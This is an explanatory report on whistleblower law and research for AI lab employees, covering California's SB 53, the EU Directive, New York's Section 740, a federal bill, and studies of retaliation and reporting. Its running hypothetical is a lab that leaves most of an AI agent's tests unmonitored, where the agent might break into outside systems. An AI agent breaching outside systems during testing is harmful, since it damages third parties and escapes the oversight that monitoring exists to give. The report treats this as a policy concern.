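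SB 53 is also narrower than comparable laws. Federal laws on aviation, cars and railways already protect workers who report dangers that break no law, although Wiener presented SB 53's protection for such reports as a first. According to a comparison by the San Francisco Public Press, the federal laws also cover contractors, and California's law on health facilities covers patients as well.

### Lawsuits in California

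No lawsuit under SB 53's whistleblower section is publicly known. The closest case is one that Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, filed against the company in June 2026. He says xAI fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and bias in its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a summary by the law firm Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik De Blouw, dates the dismissal to September 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so he will probably have to rely on older law.

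The small number of lawsuits is weak evidence of how many people have used the law, because some employees may have reported without suffering retaliation and others may have settled. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about the reports received from covered employees.

A different lawsuit may matter more to the engineer. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). He also accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026).

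California defines public nuisance by statute, so if the courts accept that running dangerous tests without adequate monitoring is one, the engineer would be reporting a violation of law. Section 1102.5 would then cover her report whatever her job title, and she wouldn't have to predict 51 casualties. Her argument is stronger even before a ruling, because she needs only reasonable cause to believe that her lab is breaking the law, and the state's attorney general has accused a similar company of breaking it in this way. That is still only an accusation, though, and her tests may be much less dangerous than OpenAI's were.

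### The EU's rules since August 2026

The 2019 Whistleblower Directive takes effect through each EU country's national law. It covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors, suppliers and job applicants. It also protects their relatives who might face retaliation at their own jobs, which could matter in AI, where couples often both work in the industry.

Protection against retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act began on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act the same day, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The EU had postponed some other parts of the Act in July but kept 2 August as its general start date, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

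The Directive protects reports of suspected breaches, so it covers a report about a danger only if the danger appears to be unlawful or at least to defeat the purpose of a rule. That is easier to argue under the AI Act than under most American law, because the Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, keep their models secure and report serious incidents. An engineer in a lab's Dublin office could reasonably suspect that leaving two thirds of an agent's tests unwatched breaches one of these duties. The lab might answer that the model is not yet on the European market, and a court would have to resolve that dispute.

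She could report through the lab's official internal channel or go directly to an authority. If the lab then punished her, it would have to prove it had other grounds. The lab could not use a confidentiality agreement against her if she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. She could not sign these rights away, even in an arbitration clause.

Alone among the four, the Directive also protects some disclosures to the public. Article 15 allows them in three situations:

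- She reported to an authority, and it took no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases.
- She reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, for example because the damage would be irreversible.
- She reasonably believes that reporting to the authority would expose her to retaliation or stand little chance of success, for instance because someone might destroy the evidence.

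These conditions set the deadline that the right-to-warn letter lacked. If she reports in January and hears nothing, in most cases she could call a newspaper in April. To call one tonight, she would need good grounds to think that tonight's tests could do serious harm, and the lab would certainly dispute those grounds.

The AI Office has run a reporting tool since November 2025. People professionally connected to the companies the AI Office supervises can use it to report anonymously in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The AI Office has seven working days to acknowledge a report, 14 to decide whether it is competent to handle it, and three months to give feedback, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

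AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds that only three staff members receive the reports and that they need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying details. AIWI advised on the tool and likes it, but says it cannot verify how these promises work in practice. The AI Office also invites reports of activities that could endanger health or public trust, but the Directive may not protect an employee who reports a danger that breaches no EU rule.

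A lab employee in California may also use the tool. The AI Office could investigate her lab if it sells models in Europe, and has the expertise to understand her report. But the Directive would not protect her job, and SB 53's list of recipients does not include foreign regulators, so anonymity would be her only real defence. Google DeepMind's staff in London are in a similar position, because Britain has left the EU and has its own whistleblower law.

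### New York's older law

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which New York's governor signed in December 2025, sets safety duties for large AI developers but has no whistleblower protections. Employees have to rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which since 2022 has protected reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" even if no law has been broken. Section 740 sets no minimum number of deaths and applies whether or not safety is part of the employee's job.

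So the engineer would be better protected at her lab's New York office than at its headquarters in San Francisco. She would still have to show that the danger was specific, which is difficult when the break-in has not happened. A possible attack on a particular hospital network is easier to describe than a general fear of what an agent might do.

Under Section 740, an employee would normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body. One exception is if she reasonably fears that the employer would destroy evidence. A court could reinstate her with back pay, and award punitive damages if the retaliation was wilful. The section does not protect a call to a newspaper.

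### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would apply a similar standard nationwide. Senator Charles Grassley introduced the bill with colleagues from both parties. It covers any failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger from AI to public safety, public health or national security.

The bill also covers security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo on OpenAI's weak security would have fitted this category well. The bill would not have protected the brainstorming document he sent to outside researchers, because it covers disclosures only to managers, colleagues with the power to act, government agencies and Congress.

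The bill's remedies are much clearer than those of SB 53. An employee would first complain to the Labor Department, and could ask for a jury trial in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The ban on retaliation covers the terms of "post-employment", so it would probably stop a lab from cancelling a former employee's equity because she spoke to a senator.

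The bill refers to a *failure* to respond to a danger, and a strict judge might hold that a lab cannot have failed to respond to something nobody had yet told it about. The engineer could answer that her lab knew it had left the tests unwatched. Someone who discovers a new danger and tells a manager the same day might have a weaker case. Congress could fix this by adding a few words.

In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), who work with AI whistleblowers, call this the strongest proposal so far. They note that federal law has used the "substantial and specific" standard for decades without requiring a catastrophe first. But they think the bills in Congress do not yet address all the pressures that keep AI insiders quiet. They want Congress to borrow tools from other whistleblower laws instead of waiting for a disaster, as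 it did in finance.

The text still leaves some of those pressures in place. It offers no financial reward to offset lost equity, does not require an anonymous channel, and sets no penalty for merely writing an unlawful gag clause. It also does not help an employee who wants an outside expert's opinion before deciding whether to report.

Businesses could reasonably object that the bill is too broad. Its definition of AI includes most systems that use machine learning, so the bill would cover a bank with a credit-scoring model as well as OpenAI. Legislators could limit the bill to the most capable models, but it would then not protect workers who find dangerous flaws in medical software.

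### What Congress has done with it

In a letter, 22 groups urged the Senate committee responsible for the bill to support it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Sen. Chuck Grassley's office. PolicySoup's tracking page for the bill, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still showed it in committee in July 2026, with no recorded activity there. In June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Neither version is known to have become law by early December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

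Bullis (2026) reports in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that lawmakers had introduced dozens of other AI bills by September. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft of a national framework, also includes whistleblower protections.

A national framework could also remove protections by overriding state law. If Congress overrode every state law specific to AI developers, SB 53's whistleblower section could disappear, while general laws such as California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 would probably survive. But if SB 53 had no force, staff could no longer rely on section 1102.5 when reporting a breach of it. A safer framework would explicitly preserve state employment protections or replace them with protections at least as strong. Grassley's bill does not mention state law, so it would probably add to existing protections.

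### The engineer under each law

Each cell in the table below gives the condition under which a law would protect the engineer. In every case, she works where the law applies, her lab has promised nothing about monitoring, and she reasonably believes that an agent could break into an outside system.

| | Her manager | A government agency | An outside researcher | A newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
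| SB 53 | Her job covers such risks, and she foresees a catastrophe | The same, if she tells the attorney general or a federal authority | None | None |
| EU Directive | She suspects a breach of the AI Act and uses the official channel | She suspects a breach | Probably none | An authority fails to act in time, or she meets one of the other two conditions |
| Section 740 | The danger is substantial and specific | The same, usually after telling the lab | None | None |
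| Federal bill, if passed | The lab mishandled a substantial and specific danger | The same, and Congress counts too | None | None |

Disclosures to outside researchers get the least protection. Even the Directive's rules on public disclosure cover releasing information to the public, and a private conversation with an expert at METR does not do that. In an emergency, an engineer in Dublin might therefore be better protected when telling a newspaper than when asking a researcher whether the emergency is real.

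### A contractor who sees the same logs

Suppose a freelance security tester, whom the lab pays directly, notices the unwatched tests. He has the same evidence as the engineer.

| | The lab's manager | A government agency | An outside researcher | A newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A court treats him as an employee | A court treats him as an employee | None | None |
| EU Directive | He suspects a breach, and the lab's channel accepts contractors | He suspects a breach | Probably none | The same conditions as for the engineer |
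| Section 740 | The danger is substantial and specific | The same, usually after telling the lab | None | None |
| Federal bill, if passed | The lab mishandled a substantial and specific danger | The same, and Congress counts too | None | None |

In California, the contractor would have to persuade a court that he is really an employee, and then that he meets the same conditions as the engineer. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a contractor who works full time for one lab on a long contract might succeed. Labs often use contractors to test their models for dangers, so SB 53 excludes many of the people most likely to notice a gap.

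A tester who works for an outsourcing firm has less protection than the freelancer, even under the federal bill. The bill protects what a worker tells managers at "the employer", which it defines as whoever pays that worker. If the outsourcing firm pays him and he warns a manager at the lab, the bill may not cover the warning. He would be safer telling his own firm, but it may not be able to change the lab's monitoring and could lose its contract with the lab. He could also go straight to a federal agency or a member of Congress, and the bill would protect him whoever paid his wages.

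## Do legal protections and reporting channels lead people to speak up?

In other industries, people report more when doing so is safer or easier, though the measured effects are mostly modest. No comparable study of AI labs is known. The evidence comes mainly from factories, building sites, listed companies and government contractors, where the typical complaint is about an injury, fraud or harassment that has already happened.

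### Reviews after three states limited secrecy

In 2019 and 2020, laws took effect in California, New Jersey and Illinois that stopped employers from using confidentiality and nondisparagement terms to hide unlawful conduct at work. New Jersey's law covered only discrimination, retaliation and harassment. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) used these laws to study what information such terms had kept workers from sharing. It combined about 3.7 million reviews on Glassdoor, where current and former staff anonymously rate their employer from one to five stars, with survey data on the share of workers in each industry who had signed such agreements. That share ranged from 41% in construction to 70% in professional and technical services.

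Sockin and colleagues found that ratings fell more in industries where the agreements were common than in industries where they were rare, and that this gap grew more in the three states than elsewhere. In an industry with average use of the agreements, ratings fell by about 0.16 stars, from an average of roughly 3.5. The comparison across industries was needed because the three states passed other laws against harassment at about the same time, which would have made a simple before-and-after comparison misleading.

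In the final version of the study, the fall was about 6%, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026). Reviewers wrote about 8% more on their employer's drawbacks but no more on its advantages, and mentions of harassment rose by 24%. In the 2022 draft, people who left poor ratings became 23% less likely to hide their job title, which suggests they were less afraid of retaliation.

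The laws allowed people to talk about unlawful conduct, but reviewers also gave lower ratings for senior management and career opportunities, which can be poor without anyone breaking the law. Vague agreements had probably kept people quiet about lawful matters too. This greater openness is encouraging for someone like the engineer, who cannot tell whether the share of unwatched tests is a secret. But people who speak more freely after such a law may overestimate how much it protects them. News coverage of the agreements accounted for about a fifth of the fall in ratings.

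The main weakness is that Sockin and colleagues knew how common the agreements were in an industry but not whether a particular reviewer had signed one. An anonymous review is also much less risky than a report to a regulator, and the evidence on official complaints is weaker. Sexual harassment charges filed with the federal government rose by 26%. Workplace safety complaints seemed to rise too, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. Workers also had new reasons to complain because of the pandemic.

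Two later drafts support the same conclusion. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found that companies affected by such laws got more press coverage and that the coverage was more negative. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that workplaces became safer and filled vacancies faster.

Weakening the agreements may also do harm. *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market* (Chen, Ma and Zhang, 2026) found that startups hired fewer women after states weakened them, apparently for fear of legal trouble, although they promoted more of the women they had. An AI lab that could no longer silence its critics might similarly avoid hiring outspoken safety researchers. However, California's limits on secret harassment settlements did not have the dramatic ill effects that critics had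 expected, according to a policy brief from Stanford's Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession (2026).

### What happened to people who spoke

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined every reported fraud at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. In the version published in 2010, employees had exposed 17% of the 216 cases, more than auditors, the media or the SEC did. A 2007 draft put the employees' share at 19%, compared with 14% for auditors and 6% for the SEC. The data exclude frauds that nobody exposed, so the share of all frauds that employees catch is unknown.

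Many of these employees suffered for speaking up. Dyck and colleagues could trace what happened to 17 of them, and 14 (82%) had lost their job, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. The percentage is a rough guide at best, because the sample is small and comes only from scandals at large companies.

A much larger study suggests that retaliation is common but most people recover from it. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) tracked as many as 1,168 employees who had sued companies for defrauding the US government. The employee reported no retaliation in only 21% of the cases, and more than a third said the company had fired them. Their incomes were later about $6,500 a year lower than those of similar colleagues. Among 89 whistleblowers with profiles on a professional networking site, the average person found a new job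 within about a year, and 52% found one at least as good as the last.

These figures may be too optimistic. Dey and colleagues used the median income of each person's neighbourhood to estimate their income, so a whistleblower who lost half their salary but kept their house would seem to have lost nothing. Also, people who keep up a professional profile have probably done better than those who don't.

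Retaliation rates depend heavily on which whistleblowers researchers count. *The Effects of Regulators’ Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) cites a 2017 survey in which 44% of people who had reported misconduct said they had experienced retaliation. The rate is far higher among people who sued, partly because employees who are treated well after a complaint have less reason to go to court.

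### When losing the job hurts less

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested whether people complain more when dismissal would cost them less. They found that after large increases in unemployment benefits, employees sent the regulator more complaints about workplace safety. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so the extra complaints were not mostly baseless. The increase came mainly from companies where retaliation was more likely, as one would expect if fear had been keeping people quiet. The main difficulty is that other things in the local economy may change at the same time as benefits.

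North Carolina halved its unemployment insurance programme after the Great Recession, providing a test in the opposite direction. Dahl and Knepper (2021), in *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, found that sexual harassment charges there became over 30% more selective, meaning that people filed only stronger cases. They estimate that cutting the maximum benefit by $1,000 reduces reporting by 4%, according to Equitable Growth, a research organisation. For that estimate, they extrapolated from one state and inferred the missing complaints from the strength of the remaining ones.

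Unemployment benefits would do little for the engineer, who stands to lose $750,000 in unvested equity.

Laws against retaliatory dismissal also seem to help if breaking them is expensive. In 1970 only California's courts let employees sue over a dismissal that violated public policy, but by 1990 the courts of 42 states did. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) compared states that adopted this rule at different times and found that the rule reduced workplace injuries and illnesses by 11% to 13%. Employees who win such a case can get punitive damages, which may be very large. Laws passed by state legislatures had weaker and less consistent effects, and worked better where employers faced larger penalties. By that standard, the $10,000 maximum fine for retaliation under California's SB 53 looks very weak.

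The study measured injuries rather than reports. Employers may have fixed hazards because they expected complaints, so the rule could have worked without anyone speaking up. The rule also protected workers who claimed compensation for an injury, which makes the effect of protecting whistleblowers hard to isolate. Injuries fell most at unionised employers, and most AI lab staff in the United States have no union.

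A right to sue can be of little use to an employee who faces retaliation. Heese and Leonelli cite an analysis of 677 retaliation complaints in which employees won only 2%, though some of the others may have been settled.

### Showing that somebody will act

People also need to know that an agency exists and will act. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, usually issues a press release when it fines an employer more than $40,000. Heese and Leonelli compared places where a fine fell just above the cut-off with places where it fell just below. After a press release, employees in the same industry and county sent OSHA about 15% more tips. The 554 releases they studied led to roughly 400 extra tips, 172 extra inspections and 845 extra violations being found.

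The effect disappeared after about six months. It depended on news coverage and on the release mentioning OSHA's whistleblower programme. Only tips about similar hazards increased, possibly because a worker who reads that a nearby factory was fined for an unguarded saw can check the saws in their own factory.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI over its safeguards and monitoring might encourage AI lab staff to speak up in the same way, since it shows them that the attorney general is interested and tells them what he objects to. If the effect followed the OSHA pattern, it would fade by about May 2027.

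### When a busy hotline is good news

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports that employees of more than 1,000 listed US companies had made through internal channels. Companies where staff used the system more, gave more detail and got more follow-up from managers had fewer lawsuits. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, a 2018 draft linked a one-standard-deviation increase in use (roughly the step from a typical company to one in the top sixth) to 3.8% fewer lawsuits and 9.1% smaller settlements. Internal Auditor, a trade magazine, reports that such companies also paid fewer and smaller government fines.

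A high number of reports can be a good sign, as in the hospital units that recorded more errors, and managers can fix a problem they hear about before it ends up in court. A hotline that receives no reports is more worrying. Suppose 30 employees notice a serious problem in a year. If each has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is only 4%, but it rises to 55% if each has a 2% chance. A board that rewards managers for low numbers gives them a reason to discourage reports.

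More reports can also mean there are more problems, so the count is more useful alongside the share of reports that proved correct and the time managers took to act on them.

The study found a link but did not establish its cause, because a well-run company may both welcome reports and give people fewer reasons to sue. NAVEX, which supplied the data, sells reporting systems and runs Anthropic's, so it benefits from the finding. The researchers also did not see the text of the reports, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). Lawsuits are a poor measure of success for the engineer's concern, since nobody can sue over a break-in that has not happened.

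### Paying people to come forward

Under the False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the government, a whistleblower can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Critics say such rewards encourage weak claims and give employees a reason to go to the government before their company has a chance to fix the problem.

Dey and colleagues tested both objections on more than 5,000 lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012. Three appeals court decisions had raised the potential rewards in only some parts of the country. The affected courts received 6.9% more lawsuits. The Justice Department investigated the average claim for 36.5% longer, and the share of cases it joined and the share that ended in a settlement both rose by about 3%. If the extra claims had been mostly worthless, we would expect officials to have dropped more of them quickly. Dyck and colleagues also found, in a 2007 draft, that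 rewards helped to expose frauds against the government without increasing frivolous suits.

This evidence against the first objection is fairly good but not conclusive. Companies sometimes settle weak cases to save money, and an investigation may take longer because the facts are murky. The answer to the second objection is less certain. The share of whistleblowers who had first complained internally did not fall, but the data cover only people who eventually sued, so they leave out anyone whose manager fixed the problem.

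The average whistleblower could expect about $140,000, which would cover more than 20 years of the estimated income loss but less than a fifth of the engineer's unvested equity. She would probably not get even that, because the reward is a share of the money the government recovers, and a lab that has broken no law owes the government nothing. A fixed prize for useful warnings would avoid this problem, but someone would have to decide which warnings were useful.

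### Why AI risk is a harder case

That decision is difficult when the harm has not happened yet. An investigator can still confirm that an invoice was false a year later, but if a year passes without an incident, the investigator cannot tell from that alone whether the engineer's warning was mistaken or led the lab to fix its monitoring in time.

Her evidence is also technical. An inspector can see that a saw has no guard, but checking her claim would require access to the lab's logs and enough knowledge to tell which tests matter. She could lose legal protection if she copied the logs as proof, but without them the agency has only her account.

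An agency without enough experts could find fewer real dangers after it starts offering rewards. Suppose it has three specialists who each need two weeks to assess a report, so they can assess 75 a year. Without rewards, the agency receives 75 reports, ten of them about real dangers, and finds all ten. With rewards, it receives 200 reports, 15 of them about real dangers. If the specialists can't tell which reports are promising before assessing them, they assess 75 at random and find only five or six of the real dangers. The Justice Department has long experience sorting fraud claims, but no agency has comparable experience with AI.

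### A fact that eight people know

An anonymous report to an agency, like one to a lab's own hotline, can contain details that identify its author, especially if her manager can rule out some of the other people who knew those details.

Suppose eight people at the engineer's lab, including her and her manager, know what share of the tests the software monitors, and an anonymous report to a government agency includes that figure. When the agency asks the lab about it, her manager starts with a one-in-eight chance that she was the source. He then rules out two people who were on leave that week, two who had defended the monitoring setup in writing, and himself, since the report criticises him. That leaves three people, so the chance that it was her is now one in three, even though the channel did not reveal who sent the report.

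If she had complained about the monitoring at a team meeting, he might think her four times as likely to be the source as either of the other two. He would then put the chance that it was her at four in six, or 67%. Raising a concern internally first, as New York's law normally requires and most labs prefer, can therefore undermine her anonymity later.

The lab can dismiss someone without being sure it has the right person. If it dismisses one of three equally likely suspects, she has a one-in-three chance of losing her $750,000, an average loss of $250,000. She also faces a two-in-three chance that the lab dismisses an innocent colleague for what she did, which may trouble her more. If her earlier complaint makes her the main suspect, the lab dismisses her.

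Many employees doubt that reporting anonymously would protect their identity. In a survey of almost 4,000 employees cited by Heese and Leonelli, 59% thought their identity would come out even if they reported anonymously, and 28% had seen or experienced a case where a whistleblower's identity came out. At an AI lab, such doubts may be justified even if everyone keeps their promises of anonymity.

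A vaguer report would be safer for her, but it would give the agency less to check. If the report said only that "most" tests run unwatched, and 40 people knew that, the manager could rule out ten of them and there would still be only about a 3% chance that she was the source.

Someone outside the group of eight could also make the report for her. Stubben, Burris and colleagues, in *Not just hearsay and rumor*, studied over two million internal reports and found that managers were more likely to believe and act on secondhand accounts than firsthand ones. Managers were nearly twice as likely to conclude that a secondhand report was correct, according to Harvard Business Review's *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (2025). They seemed to assume that a secondhand reporter wanted to help and had already checked the story. But these reports concerned ordinary workplace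 misconduct, where a manager can usually interview the people involved. A colleague who has never seen the logs could not answer an expert's questions about them, and the lab's rules on restricted projects might forbid the engineer to tell the colleague anything.
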